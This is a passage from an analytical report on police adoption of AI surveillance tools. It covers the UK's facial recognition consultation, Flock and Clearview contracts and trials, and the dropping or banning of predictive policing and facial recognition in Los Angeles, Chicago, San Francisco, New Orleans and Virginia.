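The Metropolitan Police estimates that staff costs per arrest are up to 25 per cent lower with live facial recognition than with traditional tactics. South Wales Police says that identifying someone from a stored image takes an average of 14 days without facial recognition software and minutes with it. In 2025, 46 per cent of live alerts led to an arrest.

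Officials put no monetary value on any benefit, partly because nobody had drafted the framework yet, and they say they can't know how it will change police use. They count costs of about £39,800 for senior officers to read the new guidance and about £0.5 million for a team to set up the oversight body, so the option they favour has a net value of minus £0.5 million.

The assessment also acknowledges known bias by sex, race, religion and age in the current use of facial recognition and similar technologies. Officials judge that the overall benefits justify any effects on these groups, and add that the new framework will improve testing and oversight. They may be right, but readers can't check this because the assessment gives no figures for the harms or the benefits. Officials may not have worked out these figures because they assumed the cameras were staying, but they may also have been busy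 or planned to do so in the full impact assessment due after the consultation.

### The Metropolitan Police Commissioner's speech

Sir Mark Rowley, who leads the Metropolitan Police, went further than the ministry in June 2026. In *The Commissioner's full speech on the Met's use of technology*, he said policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals through technology". He announced that the force would make static live facial recognition cameras mainstream in central London, and said he wanted drones covering every borough within a year.

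Rowley was arguing for urgency. Near the end he told his audience, "We have a choice." He thought politicians and regulators could stop the police from getting these tools, and he was asking them not to.

Rowley objected to waiting for new legislation, although Computer Weekly's headline was *Metropolitan Police chief warns against law updates amid substantial tech expansion* (2026). He said that campaigners call for new laws whenever a capability emerges, that the police already answer to at least five regulators and commissioners, and that the police would fail if they had to wait for legislation each time. Liberty (2026), a British civil liberties organisation, replied that the critical question was why the force was expanding its use of technology before strong legislation existed.

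Parliament would be slow if it had to approve every software update. But oversight conditions that must be met before use work by making an agency wait, so an argument against waiting is also an argument against those conditions. Rowley was arguing for one answer to a question that the government's consultation had left open. The consultation had asked people to choose between a flexible framework that could take in new technologies later and one in which Parliament would consider each technology separately.

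Rowley also wanted faster purchasing. He described a process in which the force might spend six months defining its requirements, three months talking to suppliers and six running the competition, 15 months in all. He proposed "proportionate checks and balances" and more emphasis on partnerships with suppliers than on rigid requirements. Some requirements go out of date quickly, but a force can use others to ask for audits and testing, and Rowley did not say which ones he would drop.

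The rivalry in his speech is between police and criminals. This partly answers the objection that police forces, unlike intelligence services, have no competitors to fall behind. But the criminals he described use AI to make deepfakes and commit fraud at scale, and blockchain to launder money. Cameras that recognise wanted people in the street do little to stop any of this. His argument better supports the software he wants for linking the force's 2,200 datasets.

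Rowley said that fingerprints and body-worn cameras worried people at first and are now essential. The Home Office gives a similar history in its consultation paper, from police photographs in the 1870s through fingerprints to DNA. *The Stories We Govern By* distinguishes between presenting AI as part of a historical progression and presenting it as a break with the past. Presenting it as a progression makes objections look like a stage that the public will get through. The examples are also selective, since most are techniques that lasted. Rowley himself mentioned one that didn't work and that police abandoned. Victorian police collected death masks of executed criminals because they believed that the shape of a skull could reveal criminality.

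Most of the speech is about results. Rowley credited live facial recognition with contributing to more than 2,000 arrests since 2024 and said that video analysis software had saved 454 officer days across 23 investigations. He also said that a live alert is nearly three times as likely to lead to an arrest as a conventional stop and search. This comparison favours the cameras, because police already have a reason to look for the people on a watchlist, whereas many of those stopped in the street turn out to have done nothing.

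Rowley also said the force can afford to spend about £6,000 per person on technology and data, while the best-funded parts of the public sector spend more than £13,000.

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) argues that people often present police AI as a way to do more with less and treat worries about racial bias as "blockers". It adds that there are very few, if any, clear examples of police AI delivering a measurable public benefit. Arrests of people wanted for rape are surely some benefit. This point holds better for claims about efficiency, which depend on what the same officers would have achieved without the tool.

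### Officials who leave room for refusal

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, lists ten assumptions behind the government's proposal in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026), including that facial recognition is spreading quickly and that police expect to be able to use emerging technologies. He does not dispute these, but he draws a different conclusion from the government's. He wants a law that prohibits any activity it does not list, unless Parliament later debates and adds it. An independent regulator would have to authorise high-risk uses in advance, and technologies without solid scientific evidence could not be used.

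Under both of the Home Office's options, use continues unless a rule limits it, whereas Webster's scheme makes use unlawful unless a rule allows it. He adds that some uses should not be permitted at all.

The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner said legislation was urgently needed because technologies like facial recognition were spreading rapidly. He treated the expected spread as a reason for stricter conditions, and a committee that would otherwise get no rules could do the same. By November 2026 he had welcomed the government's plans while asking for more detail.

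A few MPs reject the assumption that AI adoption is inevitable. A motion in the UK Parliament, with five signatures, calls on the government to halt the roll-out of live facial recognition and AI policing tools and to introduce primary legislation. MPs use such motions to put their views on record, so this one is better evidence that some MPs consider a halt possible than that a halt is likely.

The Home Office also proposes that courts could bar a force that breaks the rules from using the technology. Ministers evidently think that an individual force can do without it, at least as a punishment.

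### European plans, and what words can prove

*Automating Authority* (Jones and Lanneau, 2025), a Statewatch report, collects the plans of the European Union's police and border agencies. In October 2021 eu-LISA, which runs the EU's large policing and migration databases, drew up a roadmap of "planned & potential" AI projects that included a centre of excellence for AI. The consultancy Deloitte then worked out the details and wrote that the centre would set up frameworks "to speed up the adoption of AI". The idea for the centre seems to have come from an earlier Deloitte report, based on interviews with EU officials.

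The consultants were planning how to speed up adoption, so they took it as the aim and did not ask whether a border agency needed AI. Jones and Lanneau complain that the project went ahead without democratic scrutiny. Officials can still fail to carry out a strategy that takes adoption for granted, and eu-LISA appears to have dropped the centre. The agency told Statewatch that it would act if the member states and the European Commission considered a centre necessary.

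Jones and Lanneau also warn that new EU security policies and powers make some later decisions more likely than others. Interior ministers agreed in 2019 to create an innovation lab at Europol, the EU's police agency. Senior police officers then formed the European Clearing Board, an informal group that connects the lab with national forces. Its members lobbied over the EU's AI Act while national governments were negotiating it in the Council. According to a document that Statewatch obtained, the lobbying led to "important changes in the Council position". The changes included exceptions for police from a duty to publish the AI systems they use.

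This is the most direct evidence in these texts that officials weakened an oversight condition. However, the claim of success appears to be the lobbyists' own, and lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence. The document also doesn't show that the lobbyists believed AI was inevitable, since people who want to keep investigative methods secret would ask for the same exceptions. Jones and Lanneau, who are strong critics of these agencies, write that they found no smoking gun.

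Likewise, the British texts show how officials framed decisions, but not whether the framing caused them. Ministers announced a new law in November 2026 despite Rowley's warning, but they had committed themselves to one before he spoke. The warning may have encouraged them to make the law flexible, or they may have already wanted a flexible law, since the Home Office had listed flexibility as an aim the previous December.

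Earlier drafts of the options assessment would be better evidence than more speeches. The assessment's section for a long list of alternatives contains only two. If officials removed a pause from an earlier list, their notes might show whether they thought stopping was impossible, undesirable or outside their brief.

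## Purchasing records: which conditions were written into contracts

Contracts show what officials obtained when they bought a tool, not just how they talk about it in speeches and consultation papers. A police force that publicly promises audits can hold its supplier to them only if the contract gives it that right. Contracts rarely record why the buyer accepted the terms, so they are poor evidence of motive. Most of the records below are American because US cities and counties often publish contracts with the papers for the meetings that approve them.

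### How a city buys software

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They coded 23 hours of recordings for common themes and checked the interviews against the cities' purchasing handbooks and contract templates. Most interviewees worked in IT, innovation or purchasing, and none worked for a police department. All seven cities already used AI from outside suppliers, including licence-plate readers and gunshot detectors, and five could not have built their own.

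In a full competitive purchase, the city publishes a request for proposals that sets out what it needs, and a committee scores the vendors' written replies. In one city, ten employees marked each vendor from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then picked three to give a live demonstration. The city negotiates a contract with the winner, and in some places the council has to approve it. Every stage is a chance to add an oversight condition. Staff can ask for test results in the request, lawyers can add a right to audit to the contract, and councillors can reject the contract.

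Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI in some other way. They base this on the impressions of well-placed people, not a count of purchases, and their sample leans towards large cities reached through contacts.

### Ways round the checks

Below a set price, employees can often buy what they like with a government payment card and avoid a competition. An IT director told the researchers that his department could barely see what others bought below a five-figure limit. Another city's procurement director said the limits are meant to sort purchases by risk, using price as the measure. Price is a sensible measure for furniture, but a cheap search tool can affect as many people as an expensive one. Police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, had a facial recognition contract that cost $4,000 a year, according to Biometric Update.

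The data company Palantir gave New Orleans its crime prediction software as a "philanthropic gift". When a city receives a free tool without negotiating, it generally accepts the vendor's terms of use as they stand.

A force can also make a sole-source purchase by declaring that only one company sells what it needs. The sheriff's department in Riverside County, California, asked to buy plate readers from Flock Safety this way in 2021, partly because Flock was the only manufacturer of the Flock camera. The same reason would apply to any branded product, and other companies make plate readers. In Texas, Fort Bend County (2024) made Flock's own sole-source letter part of its contract that year.

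Cities can "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated. Flock has a ready-made licence for one such scheme, *End-User License Agreement (Insight Omnia Co-Op)* (2025). A small force may get a better price by piggybacking than it could alone, but Johnson and colleagues found that cities often do not reopen these contracts to add their own conditions.

When a grant pays for a tool, the purchase may still go through all the usual steps, but the force has little reason to compare the tool with other uses of the money, because it can't spend the grant on them.

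Vendors can also add AI to software that a city already has. Several interviewees described vendors who would not let them switch off new AI features or keep city data out of AI training. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Others found it much harder to drop office software that every department depended on.

All of this could produce weak oversight without anyone believing that adoption was inevitable. A purchasing system designed for pencils and school buses will miss many of the risks of AI, however sceptical the staff are. The study also suggests that staff refuse tools when they have the power to. In one city, where council policy made an AI review compulsory, the IT leader turned down a product when its vendor told her that basic information about the model's performance was "proprietary". In cities where reviewers could only advise,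 many purchases went ahead even though vendors had failed to meet the city's standards.

### Clearview's free trials

Clearview AI bypassed purchasing departments by offering individual officers free trials of its facial recognition app. BuzzFeed News (2020) reviewed documents showing that people at 2,228 police agencies, companies and other institutions had created accounts and run nearly 500,000 searches. Most of these clients were on free trials, which typically lasted 30 days.

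A year later the outlet published figures for publicly funded American agencies alone. People at 1,803 of them had run almost 340,000 searches by February 2020, or roughly 190 per agency. More than 7,000 people had used the app, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed the data, and BuzzFeed News warned that some searches were tests of how well the app worked.

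Techdirt's *Documents Show Hundreds Of Cops Have Run Clearview Searches* (2021) reports that more than 335 American agencies had at least tried Clearview's app. Officials at 34 of them said they learned of their employees' trials only when reporters asked. The true number could be lower, because some officials may have claimed ignorance to avoid blame. Reason suspected the New York Police Department of doing so to hide a closer relationship with the company.

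In early 2020, 270 US Customs and Border Protection employees had registered Clearview accounts, but the agency had no contract with the company in which to limit searches or require records of them. Clearview's own terms, however, can bind a customer from its first use of the product, including a free trial, as they do under the order form in *Notice of Intent Clearview AI Inc Complete Packet* (2026), which North Port, Florida, issued for a sole-source purchase.

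Clearview itself added some of the missing controls. In March 2020, after most of these searches had taken place, it began requiring a manager's approval for trials. It started asking for case numbers about a year later.

Some trials preceded large contracts. Staff at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used the app in some investigations before the agency signed a $224,000 contract in August 2020. In September 2025 its investigations branch signed one worth $9.2 million, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Other purchases stayed small. Atlas of Surveillance's *Arkansas State Police* entry records a three-year deal for $40,370.

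This could be lock-in, but agencies would also pay for a tool that proved useful in a trial, and ICE's much larger purchase came under a new administration that had prioritized immigration enforcement. Trying the app did not commit agencies to buying it, and five told reporters that they would pause or ban its use.

### Flock's cameras after the contract

Flock's cameras photograph passing vehicles, read their number plates and alert police to any on a list, such as stolen cars. The company stores the images, so officers can search for where a car has been. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026), which campaigns against the cameras, reports that Flock ran more than 120,000 of them across the United States by August 2026.

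In 2022 Flock lent 25 cameras, listed at $2,500 each, to the sheriff's office in Williamson County, Texas, for a free one-year pilot (Flock, 2022). The county joined a study of how well plate readers work, along with Flock, the police equipment company Axon and the National Police Foundation, a research body. Flock and Axon had a commercial interest in the result. The agreement let the county leave at any time, limited Flock's liability to $100 and allowed Flock to give other police forces access to search the footage.

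The pilot agreement had an initial term of one year, whereas paid contracts usually renew automatically. Flock's *Master Services Agreement* (2025) with Collin County, Texas, renews unless one side gives notice at least 30 days before the term ends. In Shrewsbury, Missouri, Flock's *Order Form* sets a first term of five years, at $20,000 a year, and renewals of two years each. With automatic renewal, those who want to stop must act, rather than those who want to continue.

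Flock can change the product during the contract. In Williamson County's agreement, the service consisted of detecting plates, searching images and sharing footage. Collin County's definition of the service, three years later, also includes audio detection and video. Under a clause headed "Updates to Platform", Flock may make any update it considers necessary or useful, including to improve the "competitive strength" of its products. It agrees not to reduce the quality of the service or materially change the contract's terms, but it does not need the county's approval. The same clause is in Flock's March 2025 contract with another Texas county and in its contract with Fort Collins, Colorado.

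This clause weakens any impact assessment done before the purchase. A county could study a plate reader and later find that it has a system for finding people. *Unless Flock is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a Flock function called FreeForm that police regularly use to search footage for people. Officers have also used it to look for vehicles with Trump flags and bumper stickers. S.T.O.P. (2026), a New York privacy group, cites WIRED in reporting that some police are testing a newer platform that flags drivers' associates and combines their movements with case files and commercial identity records.

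A town's data can also be shared more widely than the town expects. According to the ACLU of Maine's *License Plate Readers and Public Surveillance*, nationwide data sharing, including with ICE, is one of the main features of Flock's product, and the company attracts towns with free trials and steep discounts. At least five Virginia counties shared Flock data with federal immigration enforcement, according to press reports collected in *Articles & Evidence* by the activist site Stop Flock.

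### When the terms themselves changed

Some customers negotiate a fixed agreement, as Collin County did. Others accept the terms on the company's website by signing a short form that refers to them, as police in Monroe, Washington, did with Flock's order form.

Flock rewrote those online terms in February 2026. *The Deal has been Altered Further* (van Pelt, 2026) compares them clause by clause with the December version. Flock deleted its promise not to sell customer data, gave itself a permanent licence to use that data to improve its products, and removed a section that required it to strip identifying details from images used in training. The new terms sent disputes to private arbitration under the law of Georgia, Flock's home state, instead of the customer's local courts. The limit on Flock's liability now applied even if the company had been grossly negligent. Van Pelt is a critic of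 the company and not a lawyer, but quotes the clauses at length and lists some improvements, such as specific insurance cover.

The change to budget terms most directly affected buyers' ability to refuse. Many US public contracts have a "non-appropriation" clause, which lets the buyer leave if its council does not fund the contract for the next year. In Iowa and many other states, this clause also keeps a multi-year contract from counting towards the local government's legal debt limit, because the government is free to stop paying. Flock's February terms barred buyers from using the clause for "discretionary budget decisions", which would almost always include a council's decision to stop funding cameras it no longer wants.

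In August Flock reversed some of this. Haley (2026), the company's chief legal officer, announced the new terms in *Building on Trust*. Flock removed the budget restriction and restored an explicit promise not to sell data. It also gave up the right to disclose confidential customer data at a government agency's request when someone was in imminent danger, and left that decision to the customer. Haley maintains that Flock has never sold customer data, and says customers, public officials and critics influenced its contracts. He lists no change to the arbitration or liability terms.

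None of this altered agreements that customers had negotiated separately, so two towns with identical cameras may have different rights. Collin County kept throughout its right to have disputes heard in local courts, its right to end the contract for budget reasons and the exception for gross negligence.

### Clauses that carry oversight

Nobody appears to have counted how often police contracts for AI contain the clauses that would make oversight enforceable. One buyer, Collin County, obtained an agreement more protective than Flock's February terms.

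| Clause | What it would secure | Collin County's agreement with Flock |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Error rates before purchase and after major updates | None; Flock gives no warranty about results |
| Audit access | A right for an outside body to examine the system | None |
| Logs | A duty to record who searched for what, and why | None |
| Data limits | Deletion dates and limits on reuse | Footage deleted after 30 days unless the order form differs; Flock may use anonymised data permanently, including for training |
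| Expiry | An end date, after which someone must decide again | Renews automatically |
| Exit | A way out without a penalty | 30 days' notice if the county does not fund it |

A safeguard can exist even if the contract does not mention it. Flock's system keeps audit logs, for example, which supporters present as a safeguard, although the ACLU considers them an ineffective check. But if the contract does not require a feature, the company can change it in an update.

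The lack of a right to test results matters because plate readers make mistakes. In Toledo, Ohio, in April 2024, a Flock camera misread Brandon Upchurch's plate and flagged his truck as stolen. Officers set a dog on him and arrested him. *Dragnet Surveillance by Design* (Shahid, 2026) reports that the charges did not lead to a conviction, but that he lost his job and his home. The case later settled for $35,000. Under Collin County's agreement, Flock would not be responsible for inaccurate data unless it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully.

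The confidentiality clause might also hinder an outside audit. The county has agreed not to share non-public information about the features and performance of Flock's product, subject to public records law, so an auditor would probably need the company's consent to see it.

Buyers who want stronger terms can use a contract supplement published by the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments. It requires vendors to fix AI incidents and give the government a way to monitor and audit performance. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only the parts that mattered most to them. The supplement also has no effect on tools that a city acquires without negotiating.

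### Cities that left

Critics of surveillance make inevitability claims too. In December 2025 the newsletter writer Crawford (2025) argued that public opinion on plate readers "doesn't matter", because police purchasing is so isolated from politics that voters could hardly change it. This reasonably described forces that buy in secret, but events soon showed that it was not generally true.

In the year to April 2026, nearly 50 cities voted against a Flock contract or declined to fund one, according to Jay Stanley of the ACLU. In June the ACLU's *How to Fight Deployment of Flock* (2026) credited the rejections to advocates and local officials from across the political spectrum. *Too Little, Too Late* (2026), from the digital rights group EFF, reported that scores of towns had cancelled or suspended contracts by August. These figures come from opponents of the cameras and count cities that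 never signed a contract alongside those that cancelled or suspended one, but there are too many cases to dismiss as exceptions.

There is no similar count of cities that kept Flock and renegotiated. The Franklin Observer's *ACLU Claims Massive Privacy Threat in Police Cameras* reported that the ACLU has urged Massachusetts towns to turn off nationwide sharing and amend clauses that may let Flock share their data. In August 2026, Flock responded to the cancellations by cutting its default storage period from 30 days to seven. The new default reached some customers who had not asked for any changes, though police can choose a different period.

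Ending a contract can be difficult even when elected officials want to. In one city, the council president told the auditor to withhold payments to Flock, and the mayor declared a public safety emergency to keep 26 cameras running. The contract's automatic renewal was part of the dispute. Equipment can also bring staffing commitments. Chesterfield County, Virginia, proposed spending $60,000 on maintaining 141 cameras and more than $260,000 on three intelligence officers to interpret the data. If the county hires them, cancelling the cameras would also mean deciding what to do with their jobs.

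### Advice to American police in 2026

The National Police Foundation, which took part in the Williamson County study, is now the National Policing Institute. In June 2026 it published guidance on AI, *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing*. The guidance draws on a meeting that Microsoft hosted and helped pay for, with police leaders from 13 agencies, mostly on the West Coast.

The institute reports that 83 per cent of the agencies had formally deployed at least one AI tool, 61 per cent had a person or committee in charge of AI governance, and 44 per cent had given nobody any AI training. These percentages don't fit 13 agencies, since 11 out of 13 is 85 per cent. All three fit 18 respondents, so the institute may have counted people rather than agencies. Leaders who accept an invitation to discuss AI with Microsoft are also probably keener on AI than most.

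The guidance treats adoption as already happening. The institute's president told the meeting that what was missing was "not prohibition, not regulation against the use of AI", but a framework for preparing agencies to use it. The guidance lists council restrictions and moratoriums among the constraints police leaders face, and the institute advises agencies to keep preparing in the meantime. The guidance doesn't discuss whether a moratorium might be the right decision.

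But the institute also asks for stricter conditions than many contracts contain. It wants governance in place before deployment, and agencies to train their purchasing staff first, because those staff negotiate every performance standard and data clause. One participant described an agency that examined a vendor's evidence of success and found a fundamental flaw in the method. Like the British government, the institute assumes that AI will spread and demands more rules.

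The San Diego County Sheriff's Office builds some of its own tools, including a plate reader that an intern designed for existing patrol car hardware. When it uses vendors, it writes data rights and performance milestones into every contract. Being able to build its own tools makes it easier for the office to walk away from a bad offer, although few agencies could match its technology team of about 80 people.

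The Council on Criminal Justice, a policy research organisation, published a framework in 2026 for agencies choosing a particular AI tool. The institute describes five phases, from assessing the agency's readiness to continuous monitoring. An agency could decide at the readiness stage not to buy, but the institute presents the framework as a guide for agencies that are ready and its own strategy as a way for the rest to become ready. A police chief who follows that advice would treat a failed assessment as a reason to prepare better, and might never ask whether the force needs the tool.

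## Comparisons: tools that were refused, paused or dropped

Police departments sometimes decide against a tool, even one they already use. Los Angeles closed two crime prediction programmes a year apart, San Francisco barred its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on selling it to police in 2020. So agencies, legislators and sellers can all stop or reverse adoption. It is less clear how long such refusals last, or whether the same work continues under another name or in another agency.

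### Predicting places and people

Place-based prediction divides a city into small squares and estimates, mostly from past crime reports, where crime is likely to happen soon. Police then send patrols there. Person-based prediction scores individuals using their arrest records or links to victims of violence, and police visit, warn or watch those who score highest.

A prediction can be a large statistical improvement and still be of little use. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, imagine a model that picks out six future killers among 100,000 people where the old method found one. That is a 500 per cent improvement, but police would have to intervene with all 100,000 people to reach the six.

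The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran the first published randomised trial of predictive policing in 2012. RAND, an American research organisation, reported the results in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). Three districts used predictions and three served as controls. For the first three, a statistical model estimated the chance of at least one property crime over the next month in each block-sized cell, 400 feet on a side. The model used past crimes, juvenile arrests, calls about disorder and the time of year. Officers received maps that marked cells with a 40 to 60 per cent chance in orange and those with a higher chance in red.

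Both groups of districts had overtime money for special patrols. The other three districts spent theirs where property crimes had already clustered, so the trial tested whether predictions were better than an ordinary crime map, which is the right test for a department that already has one.

RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with predictions. With six districts, the study could detect only a large effect, and the police did not follow the plan. The monthly meetings meant to keep tactics consistent never took place, and monthly labour on the project fell by more than 60 per cent.

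In the first four months, though, property crime in two of the prediction districts fell by an average of 35 per cent a month compared with their controls. One command ran both districts, using two-officer cars that did not answer routine calls and a sergeant who worked only on the project. The command in the third district fitted the patrols around other calls and saw no significant change. The gain in the first two districts disappeared as the effort declined. RAND could not tell whether the tactics or the extra hours had caused the gain, but the software is an unlikely explanation, since all three districts had the same kind of map. The predicted hot spots changed so little that the department ran the model monthly instead of weekly.

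*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler et al., 2015) reported a better result from Los Angeles and Kent, England. The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a human analyst did. Patrols that followed it reduced crime by an average of 7.4 per cent, while patrols that followed the analyst had no significant effect. This randomised comparison with a real alternative is stronger than most evidence for police technology. But people who developed the software co-wrote the study, and an effect of that size depends on officers going to the predicted locations and staying for a while.

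### What Los Angeles police did with the predictions

The *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, examined everyday use of PredPol, the commercial program from the trial. The department had used it since 2011 to predict car thefts and break-ins. In January 2019 police cars made 24,247 visits to the boxes PredPol had marked on the map. About 74 per cent lasted less than a minute, so most were probably officers driving past.

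The department could not say how much time officers had spent in the boxes either. For one year in the Devonshire area, one tracking system recorded 3,877 hours and the other recorded 901. In the Harbor area, they recorded 9 and 373. The inspector general could not draw conclusions about whether the software reduced crime.

A second programme, Operation LASER, targeted gun violence, and its designers compared it to a surgeon removing tumours. In its place-based half, officers spent extra time in 40 zones. The department logged 138,498 hours there in 2018, but 51 per cent came from cars that were not in service. In three areas, the zones included a police building, so cars parked at the station counted as a police presence. Violent crime fell by 5 per cent inside the zones and 4 per cent outside them. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven of 13 areas and the same or worse in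 the other six.

Earlier evidence for LASER had looked much stronger. Homicides in the Newton area, where it began, fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. Justice & Security Strategies, the department's research partner, reported this success. It had helped design the programme and received about $413,000 of the $900,000 in federal grants spent on it.

The other half of LASER ranked people. Under the original rules, analysts gave a person five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, an arrest with a handgun and violent crimes on their record. They added one point for every "quality police contact", which the written rules did not define. Each area was supposed to list its 12 highest scorers as "Chronic Offenders".

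When the department suspended the list in August 2018, its database held 637 people, and 112 of them had no points at all. Among those with detailed scores, 44 per cent had one violent crime arrest or none. Of the eight areas the inspector general's staff visited, five had picked people on officers' informal recommendations, and two did not use the points.

As a safeguard on this list, the City Attorney's Office approved a warning in 2011 for every bulletin about a listed person, stating that the bulletin alone was not a reason to stop or arrest anyone. Only nine of the 16 areas that submitted bulletins had used the approved format. Another document told officers that "in many situations" stops should be constitutional and legal. The warning was still required, but no central office checked the bulletins, so seven areas could drop it without any decision by the department's leaders.

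Campaigners objected mainly to racial bias. According to Courthouse News, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local group, argued that the tools relied on data from racial profiling. The inspector general found that 53 per cent of active Chronic Offenders were Hispanic and 31 per cent were Black, close to the shares among people arrested for serious violent crimes. The list therefore added little to the racial disparity already present in arrests. A separate study of the PredPol trial found no significant change in the proportion of minority people among those arrested. Neither finding shows whether the arrests were fair.

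### Chicago's list of people at risk

Chicago's Strategic Subject List was an attempt to prevent murders by finding likely victims. The Illinois Institute of Technology built the model for the city's police. Its first version counted how many of the people arrested with someone had later been murdered, then did the same for the people arrested with those co-arrestees. In March 2013 the police put 426 people on the list and let district commanders decide what to do about them.

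Three of the 426 people on the list were murdered in the following year, out of 405 homicide victims in the city. People on the list were 233 times as likely to be killed as the average resident, yet more than 99 per cent of them survived the year, and more than 99 per cent of the victims were not on it. The developers later reported that 29 per cent of the top 400 people in a newer version were involved in gun violence over 18 months. That is far more accurate, but involvement in gun violence is a much broader outcome than being murdered.

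Saunders and colleagues compared the people on the list with others who had similar records and risk scores but whom the police had left off. Being on the list did not make someone less likely to be shot or killed. It made them 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although the numbers were small, with nine arrests on the list and five in the matched group. Murders in the city fell after the list appeared, but the researchers found similar drops when they pretended it had begun several months earlier, so the decline was already under way.

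Commanders had received no practical guidance. Of 48 presentations at the department's performance meetings, 69 per cent did not mention the list. Most districts told officers to make contact with the people on it. Some officers seem to have used it to look for suspects after a shooting, although it was a list of possible victims and no one had decided to change its purpose.

Chicago police retired their risk models in November 2019. Two months later, the city's inspector general reported that the scores had been unreliable, officers had been poorly trained and access controls had been weak.

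### Why departments stopped

Los Angeles ended LASER in April 2019, a month after the inspector general's review and a day after members of the civilian Police Commission questioned such programmes at a meeting. The police department's spokesman called the data inconsistent and said the department wanted to "reassess" it, according to a report carried by Government Technology. The police had run the programme for more than seven years, and its faults came to light only after the commission ordered a review.

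PredPol lasted another year. BuzzFeed News reported that a department memo ended its use immediately on 15 April 2020 because of the pandemic's effect on the city's budget. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition said that his group's organising was the real reason. The previous October, the coalition had collected 450 academics' signatures on a letter rejecting the thinking behind the algorithm.

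Money probably explains why the LAPD dropped PredPol when it did. In 2019 the inspector general had found that the company was supplying the software for free. A year later the police chief, Michel Moore, was weighing "cost projections of hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). But the budget doesn't explain why Moore chose to cut PredPol in particular. The department had struggled for years to show that the software worked, campaigners had made it unpleasant to keep, and these problems and the cost reinforced one another as reasons to drop it.

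Other departments gave simpler reasons. Many had stopped using predictive policing software because it did not reduce crime and told officers what they already knew from patrolling, according to a Los Angeles Times story, *LAPD will end controversial program* (2020). *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, describes how police in Hagerstown, Maryland, cancelled a $15,000-a-year service in 2018. A study they had commissioned found that the service was ineffective and that crimes reported at the police station had skewed its predictions. Pittsburgh suspended its programme in June 2020, and Oakland's council voted unanimously to ban predictive policing in January 2021.

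These cases contradict the claim that agencies cannot give up a tool once they depend on it. They fit the measured-benefit explanation fairly well, because poor results did lead agencies to drop tools, though often slowly. They also suggest that it matters whether someone outside the programme measures the results. The studies in Hagerstown and Los Angeles found faults that a vendor or a programme's designers had little reason to look for.

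### New names for old functions

The inspector general's review noted that Los Angeles police already planned to move to "precision policing", which combines detailed crime analysis with neighbourhood partnerships. In April 2020, the month it stopped using PredPol, the department announced Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing. LPE Project's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, written from the campaigners' side, calls this a new surveillance framework and accuses reform groups of helping the state to absorb protest. Inverse's *LAPD's new data-driven policing is just as racist as its old ways* concluded in 2021 that the department's replacements had largely the same flaws.

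Whether the old programmes returned depends on what counts as a return. Police mapped crime long before they used algorithms, and a department that gives up PredPol will still send patrols to places with many thefts. Going back to an ordinary map solves the problem if the complaint was that the software added nothing to it, but would do little if the complaint was that biased records determined where policing was intensive. A list that scores named people is different, because without it the police lose a reason to visit particular people.

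PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023, when SoundThinking, which makes a gunshot detection system, took over some of its staff and technology.

Predictive policing has meanwhile spread in federal agencies. In September 2026 Techdirt discussed a finding by the news site 404 Media that the US Border Patrol has secretive units that do this work. The units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Police in a city that has banned predictive policing could therefore still act on a federal agency's predictions, even if the city owns no such software.

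### Three bans on facial recognition

San Francisco's elected Board of Supervisors voted in May 2019 to ban city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition or information obtained from it. The ban did not apply to private companies or to federal agencies at the airport and port. The supervisors amended it within months because it had accidentally covered city employees' phones that unlock with a face.

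Police found ways around the ban. In 2020 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that officers in a gun case had circulated a suspect's picture and a regional intelligence centre had sent back a name from a face search. Douglas MacMillan of the Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies to run at least five face searches since the ban. The department said none had produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, which had also restricted the technology, got a neighbouring force to run searches for them at least 13 times.

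Police made five known requests in about five years, while a large force can make hundreds of searches in a year, so the ban seems to have greatly reduced use even though the requests went against its purpose. The true number may be higher, since officers may not record favours they ask of friends in other forces. In March 2024 voters weakened the wider surveillance law that contained the ban, by letting police try new surveillance tools for a year before submitting a policy for approval.

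New Orleans banned both facial recognition and predictive policing in December 2020. Its police had other sources of surveillance. *Neighborhoods Watched*, a 2021 investigation by the local news outlet The Lens, describes tools that city departments, semi-independent agencies and private nonprofits maintained. In July 2022, with violent crime rising, the city council let police use facial recognition to identify suspects in violent crimes. Officers had to send a still image to trained examiners and report their searches to the council.

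MacMillan and his colleague Aaron Schaffer reported in 2025 that officers had also been receiving live alerts on their phones since early 2023 from Project NOLA, a private nonprofit with its own network of more than 200 face-matching cameras. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests. New Orleans had earlier loosened its ban in exchange for oversight conditions, but those conditions did not cover Project NOLA's alerts. The police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025, and the council was soon considering whether to allow live use.

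Virginia's legislature passed a law in 2021 that forbade local and campus police to buy or use facial recognition unless a later statute authorised it. State police were outside the ban. The authorising statute took effect in July 2022, only a year after the ban had. It lets police use the technology for a list of purposes, such as identifying a suspect, a victim or a dead body. It also attaches conditions:

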